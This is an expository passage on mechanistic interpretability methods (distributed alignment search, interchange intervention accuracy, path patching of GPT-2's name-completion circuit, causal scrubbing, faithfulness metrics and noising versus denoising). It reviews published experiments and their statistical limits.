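Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three layers of ReLU units on hierarchical equality, using random vectors as the objects. The networks reached perfect accuracy, even on objects that were not in the training data. The researchers then used DAS to test three high-level models that all solve the task. One has a variable for each of the two equalities, one has a variable for the first equality only, and one stores the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. The table gives IIA in percent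 for a network with 16 units per layer and 8 directions per variable. The last column gives the best layer 1 score from two alignments with ordinary neurons.

| High-level model | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100 | 57 | 50 | 73 |
| First equality only | 90 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| First object | 52 | 53 | 51 | 50 |

In layer 1 the network fits the algorithm with both equalities, and the score for the first object is close to chance. The 90% in the second row is probably due to a failure of the search. The subspace that holds the first equality in the perfect alignment would work equally well for the second model, but gradient descent did not find it. A low score from DAS is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent.

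A second rotation, applied inside the subspace for the first equality to find a smaller one for the identity of the first object, reached only 51%. The subspace therefore seems to encode the relation but not the objects. The same test gave the opposite result in BERT. On the entailment task where the swaps of 2020 had found partial agreement, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in layer 9 for the variable "which noun is more general". But a second rotation split that subspace into parts for the two nouns, with an IIA of 97% to 98%, so the subspace apparently stores both words and later layers compare them. The algorithm still describes BERT correctly at its own level of detail, but the perfect score alone would have suggested that the comparison was already complete in layer 9.

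These scores were measured on the training pairs, and each is the best of three runs, which weakens them as evidence. The neuron search that DAS was compared with was also weak, since it tried only windows of neighbouring neurons. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) repeated the experiment on a similar network with ten random seeds and held-out pairs. DAS did as well as before, averaging 99.7%, and the paper's own method reached 99.3% without any rotation. That method records how swapping each neuron changes the output, matches these effects to those of the algorithm's variables, and shifts the best-matching neurons towards their source values by different amounts. Such shifts are more flexible than plain swaps, but the result suggests that much of the gap between DAS and the neuron search in 2023 came from a poor choice of neurons.

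Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. With enough directions to search, DAS finds some that change the output as an algorithm requires, even in an untrained network.

### Price comparison in Alpaca

DAS leaves the researcher to choose k, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still describes a manual search for it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made k learnable too and called the result Boundless DAS. Each rotated coordinate i gets a weight M_i between 0 and 1, and its patched value is

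M_i · (source value) + (1 − M_i) · (base value).

The weights depend on two learned boundaries, c1 and c2:

M_i = σ((i − c1)/β) · σ((c2 − i)/β),

where σ is a function that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. Coordinates well inside the boundaries get a weight near 1 and those well outside get one near 0. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the edges until each coordinate is either swapped or left alone.

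They applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, which was large for such work in 2023. They told it to answer yes if an item's price was between two given limits and no otherwise. With limits of $1.30 and $8.55, for example, the answer for $3.50 is yes. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The table lists four high-level models that would always be right, with the best IIA that DAS found for each at any site. The floor is the approximate IIA with a random rotation.

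| High-level model | Intermediate variables | Floor (%) | Best IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower limit? | 50 | 90 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and is the amount below the upper limit? | 50 | 86 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two limits | 60 | 70 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits as one unit | 60 | 72 |

All four give the same answers on every ordinary input, so behaviour alone cannot separate them, but the patching results clearly support the first two. An IIA above the model's own accuracy is possible because a swap sometimes repairs a mistake. The boundary variables appeared at a token shortly after the amount, around layer 10, and later at the final token. Each needed 5% to 10% of the 4,096 directions.

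The controls are more persuasive. At that token in layer 10, a random rotation lowered the IIA of the two-boundary model from 83% to 53%. An alignment that Wu and colleagues learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 still scored about 95% when they changed the limits to $2.51 and $5.51. The two-boundary alignment lost only 3 points when irrelevant text came before the instruction, or when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

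They also trained Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA with random weights. Its score reached up to 69% at some tokens, little more than the 66% from always giving the most frequent label, and fell to 0% on every transfer test. The transfer tests thus showed that the alignment had only fit accidents of one random network. Later work with richer, non-linear alignment maps got far higher scores from untrained language models.

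The experiment establishes that Alpaca has states that act much like the two comparisons across several wordings of the task, and that the midpoint and the bracket explain the patches much less well. Wu and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion than their measurements support, that Alpaca solves the task by implementing the model with two boundary variables. Each patch took its states from a single source, so none combined a lower-limit variable from one input with an upper-limit variable from another, and we saw that such joint patches can expose a hidden route. The scores are also maxima over many sites and three runs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that other abstractions might also be correct even if the IIA were 100%.

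### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These experiments used different tasks and input pairs, so their scores are hard to compare. The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixed a set of tasks, language models and input pairs. One of its tracks tests how well each method finds the states that stand for a given variable, using IIA to score most tasks.

In its simplest task, the prompt states the colour of an object, asks for it, and offers four lettered options. The high-level model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base has the letters X, C, P and A, with the right option second, and the source has the letters K, B, Q and D, with the right option fourth. Patching the position should make the network answer "A", the fourth letter of the base, while patching the answer letter should make it answer "D", the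 fourth letter of the source. Whole-state patching can't do both at one site, because it copies everything there.

Another task is adding two-digit numbers, where the variable is the carried 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, then replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The table shows IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Gemma is Google's Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, and Llama is Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The last two rows come from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026).

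| What the patch swaps | Position, Gemma | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 44 (77) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Subspace from DAS | 77 (93) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Subspace from the 2026 method | 76 (92) | 38 (46) | 52 (64) |
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |

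DAS was the best of the original methods overall. This is unsurprising, since it was the only one that built its features from the high-level model's answers, while the others selected among existing features. Sparse autoencoders, which describe a state as a combination of a few of many thousands of learned features, did no better than plain neurons. For the carry, DAS barely beat a random subspace in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these networks may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no linear subspace captures.

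Several groups have since tried to beat these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in a shared task on the benchmark added non-linear functions to DAS and raised the average score for the country of a city in Llama from 58% to 70%. It also warns that such functions may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the network. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) replaces directions that hold throughout activation space with separate descriptions of local regions. Its method beat autoencoder features by up to 16 points on the city task and up to 15 on multiple choice.

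Chang and colleagues shortened the search by first choosing layers with their method for matching effects, then running DAS only on those layers. On the multiple-choice task, this took 25 minutes and reached an average IIA of 88%, compared with about 510 minutes and 90% for a full DAS search of Gemma's 26 layers.

Muratore and Mathis's method does not require a complete algorithm. IIA depends only on the high-level model's answer after an intervention, so the researcher instead declares the possible answers and a rule for transferring them. For the position variable, the rule is that each of the base's four letters should receive the probability that the network gave to the source's letter in the same position. With the same data and amount of training, the resulting subspaces score about as well as those from DAS, except on the city task, where they score lower.

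Training on the network's own outputs instead of the correct answers also makes a difference on questions the network gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis tested this on 111 held-out pairs of school science questions in which Gemma answers the source question incorrectly. If a subspace carries Gemma's own choice, the patch should transfer that wrong choice. It did so in 86% of the pairs after training on Gemma's probabilities and in 72% after training on the correct answers. Training on the correct answers did about a point better on the benchmark's own score, because that score is based on correct answers and excludes questions the network gets wrong. A subspace can therefore fit the task better while carrying the network's actual state less well.

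They also repeated the kind of transfer test that Wu and colleagues had used on Alpaca. Subspaces they had trained on one set of option letters moved the answer to the source's position in at least 92% of pairs when only the source used digits as labels, but in only 45% to 49% when only the base did. Gemma answers questions with digit labels correctly 95% of the time, so it seems to rely partly on some other state for them, which a test on letters alone would have missed. Subspaces from DAS behaved the same way.

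A high score also may not mean that a learned subspace does the same thing in the unpatched network as it does under a patch. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that on another benchmark, CausalGym, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole state containing the subspace.

### What a sample of patches supports

Every IIA in this section is an average over a chosen population of interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes to state that population first and then to treat the measured score as an estimate. If we draw n pairs of base and source independently from the population, the measured share of matches lies within

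ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true IIA with probability at least 1 − δ. This is Hoeffding's inequality, and it holds for any network. For 95% confidence, 100 pairs give a margin of about 14 percentage points and 1,000 pairs give 4. A margin of 1 point takes more than 18,000 pairs.

Many published differences are smaller than that. One pair changes Muratore and Mathis's multiple-choice score by 0.8 points, so they tested about 125 pairs. With that many pairs, the best-layer score of 92% is compatible with a true IIA of roughly 86% to 96%, even by an exact calculation, which gives a tighter range than Hoeffding's bound. That range includes the 93% for DAS, so we can't tell the two scores apart. If all 1,000 patches in a sample match, we can be 95% confident that the true IIA is above 99.7%, but we can't conclude that every aligned intervention matches, as strict causal abstraction requires.

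These margins assume that the researcher fixed n in advance and tested one alignment. Someone who watches the score and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin, about 9 points instead of 4 after 1,000 pairs in Asiaee's simplest version. Someone who tries K sites and reports the best should allow each site an error probability of only δ/K. To estimate the score of a single best site, it is simpler to use a fresh set of pairs. Asiaee also gives a method that exploits low variance in the scores and often cuts the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30.

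Testing more interventions doesn't make up for drawing them from an unsuitable population. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and proposed as its explanation a smaller network that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped a random selection of those units between two images and checked whether both networks gave the same answer. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. The network and the explanation were the same in both cases, so a fidelity score is meaningful only if we also know how severe the swaps were.

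The price comparison task shows the same dependence. The two-boundary model's IIA was 88% on prompts that Alpaca answers correctly and 71% on prompts it gets wrong. The benchmark's rule of dropping the prompts a model gets wrong would have hidden this difference.

Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score from identification, the question of whether the chosen abstraction captures the network's causal structure. More patches from the same population improve only the estimate. If two subspaces or two algorithms predict the same outputs throughout that population, they have the same IIA at every sample size, and only a different kind of intervention can tell them apart.

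## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2: path patching and tests of a whole circuit

DAS starts from an algorithm and searches a network for the algorithm's variables. Wang and colleagues started instead from the network's output when they studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They looked for the attention heads that produced the output, then for the heads that those depended on. The result is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to produce the behaviour. It contains 26 of the network's 144 attention heads.

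### The heads and their roles

At each position, an attention head computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more the head copies of the value at that key's position. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, and values determine what it copies.

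The circuit is meant to carry out the short algorithm that rules out the repeated name. Wang and colleagues sort its heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Looks at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The token after the first "John" | First "John" | Marks this position as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name repeats, and where |
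| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | The token after the first "John" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final token | Second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Final token | "Mary" | Copies the name it looks at to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final token | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name it looks at |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final token | Varies | Takes over if the name movers fail |

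The S stands for the subject of the second clause, here John.

### Path patching, step by step

Take head 7.9, an S-inhibition head (layer 7, head 9, counting from 0). It might write to the output itself, feed a head in layer 8, or change what a name mover in layer 9 looks for. As in the equality network, ordinary patching combines these routes and path patching separates them. In a transformer, path patching of the connection from head 7.9 to the query of name mover 9.9 works as follows:

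1. Run the network on the original prompt and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Simon gave a drink to". Cache the output of every head in both runs.
2. Start another run on the original prompt. Give head 7.9 its output from the altered prompt, and freeze all other heads at their cached outputs from the original prompt. Let the MLP layers and the rescaling steps recompute.
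3. In this run, work out the query that head 9.9 would form at the final token, and record it.
4. Run the original prompt once more with nothing frozen. Overwrite only the query of head 9.9 with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute, including the head's attention, its output and all later layers.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched run, and average over many prompt pairs. Wang and colleagues used more than 200.

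Step 2 freezes the heads in layer 8, so the recorded query can differ from the original only through head 7.9's output to the residual stream, either directly or through the MLP layers. Without this freezing, head 7.9 could also have affected the query through heads 8.6 and 8.10, which are S-inhibition heads too. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching does not distinguish between one component affecting another directly and affecting it only through a third.

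A path effect also shows which input of the receiving head matters. An effect through the query means that head 7.9 influences where head 9.9 attends, whereas an effect through the values would mean that it influences what head 9.9 copies. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", though this doesn't show what information the S-inhibition heads send.

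### From the output back to the names

Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from each head to the final residual stream. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference most, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it. The first three, called name movers, had an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's value and output weights as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

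Wang and colleagues then patched paths into the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. A single IOI pair cannot show whether these heads send the repeated name or its position, so they patched in the heads' outputs from prompts that changed the name, the position, or both. The table gives the logit difference after each patch.

| Repeated name in the source | Position unchanged | Position reversed |
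|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position makes the network prefer "John", but it would have no effect if these heads sent only the identity of the repeated name. The six results roughly fit the formula 2.31 P + 0.99 N, where P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and N is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The heads therefore carry two variables where the short algorithm has one, and the position counts for more than twice as much as the name. This is the study's best evidence for interpreting the heads as carrying variables, because some of the patches would have left the output unchanged if the simpler hypothesis were true.

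The search then turned to the values of the S-inhibition heads, which depend on the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching the position signal in those heads produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing only the names had less than 8% of that effect, so these heads supply mainly the position and very little about the name. Tracing the keys of the induction heads led to the previous token heads.

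Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers last. They knocked out all three name movers to see whether they had missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Earlier measurements had missed these heads because their effect depends on the state of the name movers. The researchers kept the eight strongest that belonged to no other class, using a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary.

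The study covers only attention heads. Knocking out any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but knocking out all the MLP layers after the first made the network fail at the task. The 26-head circuit therefore explains how heads pass names around, but not what the MLP layers do.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues knock out heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. They use reference prompts with three unrelated names and average separately for each sentence template. This removes information about which name repeats but keeps what the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next.

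The reference prompts have to be chosen carefully. In a companion post for Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the study, the team describes an earlier version that averaged over ordinary IOI prompts. Those prompts all contain a repeated name, so the average still encoded the repetition, and knocking out the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to have almost no effect.

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in C are left intact, and let M be the whole network. The three tests are:

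- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit there should be some K for which removing v as well makes a large difference, |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|.

The faithfulness gap between the circuit and the whole network is 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit alone achieves 87% of the network's logit difference. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers and some weaker heads, has a gap of only 0.1. If we judged by faithfulness alone, we would choose the smaller circuit, even though it leaves out half of the full circuit's heads.

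Completeness is meant to prevent this. Suppose a network has two identical mechanisms and answers correctly if either one works. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if K is that mechanism, removing K from both leaves the circuit with nothing while the network still succeeds, so the gap is large. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, which gives 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets to check. It did well on random subsets and on whole classes of heads, where the 13-head circuit did badly. A greedy search, which built up K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. On this test, the hardest of the three, the 26 heads did no better than the 13. The subsets the search found mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

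Every head passed the minimality test with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because the researcher may pick whichever K makes the head look important.

None of these tests depends on what the heads are supposed to compute. If we swapped the labels "induction" and "S-inhibition" in the table above, all three scores would stay the same. The tests support a relevance reading for a set of heads, and faithfulness also supports a rough share reading. The evidence for the variable reading comes from the separate experiments on each class.

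Wang and colleagues tested one prediction of the algorithm. If the network finds the answer by ruling out a repeated name, it should make more errors when the right name is repeated as well. When they repeated the right name by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the share of prompts on which the network ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the share was 0.4%.

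### Patching every path outside the hypothesis

Path patching, as Wang and colleagues used it, changes one connection and leaves the rest of the network alone. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turned it into a test of a complete hypothesis, which lists the paths that matter. The test gives every path not on the list a different input.

To do this, they rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f0 and f1, that each add their output to a running sum:

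G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times, once for each path, so we can number the copies:

G = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0.

The hypothesis that f1 does not use f0's output predicts that feeding a different input to x3 alone changes nothing. The proportion explained is 1 − U/T, where U is the average change in the output when all the supposedly unimportant paths receive the other input, and T is the average change for a baseline hypothesis.

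Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction, the ability to continue a sequence such as "A B … A" with "B", in a small transformer with two attention layers. According to the standard account, a previous token head marks "B" as the token after "A", and an induction head then finds that mark and copies "B". They split the account into claims about the induction heads' values, queries and keys. These claims explained 64%, 49% and 53% of the effect separately, but only 28% together. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the combined figure to 49%. The percentages are measured against the claim that the induction heads don't matter, so the standard account improved on that baseline but left out most of what these heads use.

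### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) specifies what components of the network stand for, which a list of paths does not, by pairing them with variables of a proposed algorithm. If this hypothesis implies that two inputs put a component in equivalent states, the method can swap those states, and it makes as many of these swaps as it can at once.

In the hand-built equality network, for example, the hypothesis pairs units 1 and 2 with B1 (whether the first pair is equal) and units 3 and 4 with B2 (whether the second pair is equal).

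1. Draw a reference input, say (0, 0, 1, 0), whose first pair is equal and second pair unequal.
2. Draw a random input whose first pair is also equal, and take the states of units 1 and 2 from it.
3. Independently, draw a random input whose second pair is also unequal, and take the states of units 3 and 4 from that.
4. Give every component that the hypothesis calls irrelevant its state on a random input.
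5. Compute the output, repeat many times, and compare the average performance with that of the untouched network.

If the hypothesis has several layers of variables, we repeat steps 2 to 4 on the inputs of each component. In this network the answer never changes, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance. Now suppose we claim that unit 3 alone stands for B2 and unit 4 is irrelevant. Both units are then 0 in three-eighths of the runs on the same reference input, and the network wrongly answers "true".

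Redwood Research tests whether a component is irrelevant by replacing its state with one from a random input, instead of setting it to zero or to its mean. Irrelevant here means that the component's state carries no information the task needs, even if the network would work less well without the component. Resampling removes any link between the state and the current input, but still uses a state the component really produces.

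One of the published examples is a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Under the hypothesis, two heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis was scored on a scale where 0% is the loss with shuffled labels and 100% is the network's own loss. It recovered 88% when it included details of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it included details about the third head, and 72% when it included both. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more opportunities to fail.

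Variengien, a co-author of the IOI study, later scrubbed the IOI circuit. When he let the MLP layers carry information along every path of the circuit, the logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original. When he also restricted the paths through the MLP layers, it was 0.83, or 22%. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points around the 50%. The same circuit had scored 87% for faithfulness. Variengien gives two reasons for the gap: resampling does more damage than mean ablation, and scrubbing tests connections, while the faithfulness test keeps or removes whole heads. He still thought the circuit was among the best small sets of paths, but concluded that many other paths matter.

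### What scrubbing and causal abstraction each accept

Scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve the behaviour, whereas causal abstraction also makes swaps that should change the output, and checks that it changes to what the algorithm predicts. Because scrubbing never compares the model's output with the algorithm's answer, it can accept an algorithm with a wrong final step. For example, if we replace C = eq(B1, B2) in the equality algorithm with "C is true if both pairs are equal", the permitted swaps are the same and the score is still 100%. Causal abstraction rejects this algorithm even without a patch, because the algorithm gives the wrong answer when both pairs are unequal.

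Scrubbing is, however, a stricter test than an IIA for a single variable. Earlier, only joint patches exposed the hidden site with its own copies of B1 and B2. Scrubbing also exposes this site by giving it a state from a random input, which reverses the answer in a quarter of the runs.

In networks with several layers of variables, scrubbing can make changes that no joint patch can. An ordinary patch gives the same state to every later component that reads from the patched one, but scrubbing can give two of those later components states from different inputs. It can therefore reject a hypothesis because two later components rely on receiving matching details that the hypothesis doesn't mention.

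Like IIA, a scrubbing score depends on the inputs. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot determine which one a component detects. A hypothesis can also score too high if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers, because scrambling them may improve the network's performance.

Scores in the middle of the scale are also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, a *Causal Scrubbing* co-author wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Even a high percentage can mislead, as a review of the companion post on the IOI study shows. Suppose guessing gives a loss of 10, the full model 2.1 and the explained part 2.6. The explanation recovers 93.7% of the performance, but a model with a hundredth or a thousandth of the parameters might also reach 2.6, so the explanation could be missing everything that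 distinguishes the larger model.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices that go into a faithfulness score, including what to ablate, what to put in its place and at which token positions. Seven earlier studies had made seven different combinations of these choices. Miller and colleagues then varied them for the IOI circuit:

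- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With mean ablation at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%.
- Resampling from prompts with three unrelated names gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ignoring token positions lowered the score too.
- The circuit did better on prompts that mention the repeated name first than on those that mention it second.

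The first result is awkward because ablating connections best fits the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who describe the circuit in terms of connections. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole network does.

The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. The original study's method, dividing the averages, gives 85%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found outliers of tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The 87% therefore describes an average and does not mean that the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour on a typical prompt.

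They argue that part of this variation is legitimate, because the ablation helps define the task. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true circuit is known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection belongs in the circuit if ablation sets it to zero, which destroys that information, but not if ablation resamples it, which leaves the information intact. Three automatic search methods that seemed to make mistakes on this network recovered the circuit perfectly once they used resampling both to run the search and to define the correct circuit. Similarly, a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the network output a name at all should ablate to zero, and one who wants to leave that out should ablate to the mean.

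In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced the scores with three statistical tests. An ideal circuit should outperform the full network on about half of all prompts, the network without the circuit should perform independently of the full network, and no connection should be superfluous. Circuits compiled into a network by hand passed all three tests, while the IOI circuit failed all three. Removing about 20% of its connections had little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier minimality result, because Shi and colleagues removed connections from the otherwise intact circuit, whereas Wang and colleagues could first knock out other heads.

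The first of these tests is very strict, because a circuit that was slightly but consistently weaker than the network would fail it. In a more lenient test, the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. Wang and colleagues had found something specific to the task, even if their circuit left out part of the mechanism and included unnecessary parts.

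### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the three criteria, but "completeness" often means something weaker now. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines both scores on a common scale. If m is the performance measure and ∅ the network with everything ablated, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

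A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Measuring this version of completeness takes only one knockout, of the whole circuit. It would detect a duplicate mechanism missing from the circuit, but it doesn't test the smaller subsets on which the IOI circuit did worst.

Comparisons with random circuits have become more common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones of the same size, and all 75 do better than the random ones. Some studies also repeat their main experiments with another ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, uses zero ablation and then mean ablation. The choice of ablation doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model that has learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads returned it to ordinary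 addition on 100% of problems, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a state specific to each problem.

Researchers still have no agreed standard for the ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies networks trained to have few connections. It uses mean ablation and reports that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In its early experiments, activation patching made it easier to get good scores but produced less satisfying circuits.

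Circuits for harder behaviours can also be much larger. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measures the margin by which a model prefers the right label after seeing labelled examples. Under resampling, a circuit of 79 heads fell 0.28 short of the intact model's margin of 0.55 on one type of label, while a random set of similar size fell 0.65 short. An extended circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model, again showing that a circuit can exceed 100% by leaving out components that oppose the answer.

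The IOI circuit has become a poor test of whether AI agents can do this kind of research, because an agent that "discovers" the circuit may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an account of the circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5, which names the main classes of heads and refers to the published work, though it wrongly credits Anthropic. GPT-5 also wrote that the S-inhibition heads suppress the logit of the repeated name, whereas path patching had shown that they act through the name movers' queries.

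Even when a small circuit reproduces a network's answer, the network can sometimes still produce that answer without it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the circuits reached at least 95% of the full network's probability for the right word. Knocking out the same 20 neurons cut the network's probability for that word to a fifth or less on only 11 of the prompts. On some of the other five, much of the probability remained, which suggests that redundant pathways supported the same word.

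## The same circuit remeasured: effects that depend on other components

Wang and colleagues missed the backup name movers at first because those heads do little while the name movers are working. If a head's effect depends on the state of other heads, that effect has more than one value, and noising and denoising can give different ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task in both directions. For head 9.9, a name mover, denoising gave an effect of 2.575 logits and noising gave 0.294.

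### One site, two indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In a patching experiment, the cause is the change from the altered prompt to the original one, the outcome is the logit difference, and the mediator is the site. The bypass is every other route from the prompt to the output. Every site in a transformer has a bypass because each layer passes on the residual stream it receives along with its own output. A head's bypass also includes the other heads in its layer.

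Write Y(m, b) for the output when the site has its state from prompt m and the bypass has its state from prompt b, with o for the original prompt and a for the altered one. Two of the four combinations, Y(o, o) and Y(a, a), are ordinary runs. Denoising produces Y(o, a) and noising produces Y(a, o). The two effects are

denoising effect = Y(o, a) − Y(a, a)
noising effect = Y(o, o) − Y(a, o).

Both exchange the same state at the site, but the bypass carries the altered prompt in the first line and the original prompt in the second. The difference between the two effects is the interaction:

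interaction = Y(o, o) − Y(a, o) − Y(o, a) + Y(a, a).

The noising effect is therefore the denoising effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, because the bypass still runs on the altered prompt and only the site passes on the change. A positive interaction means the site matters more when the rest of the network runs on the original prompt, and a negative one means it matters less.

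The pure direct effect, Y(a, o) − Y(a, a), is the effect of changing the bypass while leaving the site as it was. The total effect is the sum of the pure indirect effect, the pure direct effect and the interaction. In the invented IOI figures from the first section, this is 2.8 + 5.6 − 1.4 = 7.0. The site's share is 40% if we leave the interaction out and 20% if we count it as the site's, and the measurements give no reason to prefer either figure.

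Judea Pearl introduced the term "natural indirect effect" in 2001 and defined it with the bypass held at the baseline. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call that effect "pure" and, following a later convention, use "natural" for the noising effect. Both labels assume that the altered prompt is the baseline.

Epidemiologists have studied such interactions for decades. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a case in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and prevent it in older ones. The effect of alcohol on infection is then undefined until we specify an age.

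### OR and AND

Two toy outputs show how far noising and denoising can disagree. Let m be the state of the site and b the state of the bypass. Both are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one.

| Output | Y(o, o) | Y(a, o) | Y(o, a) | Y(a, a) | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(m + b, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| m · b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

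The first output is a logical OR. Either state is enough, so removing one leaves the output unchanged, and noising misses the site. The second output is a logical AND, which needs both states, so denoising misses the site because restoring only one doesn't restore the output. Heimersheim and Nanda described these two cases in 2024, with backup heads as an example of OR and a head that depends on an earlier head as an example of AND. In their terms, denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

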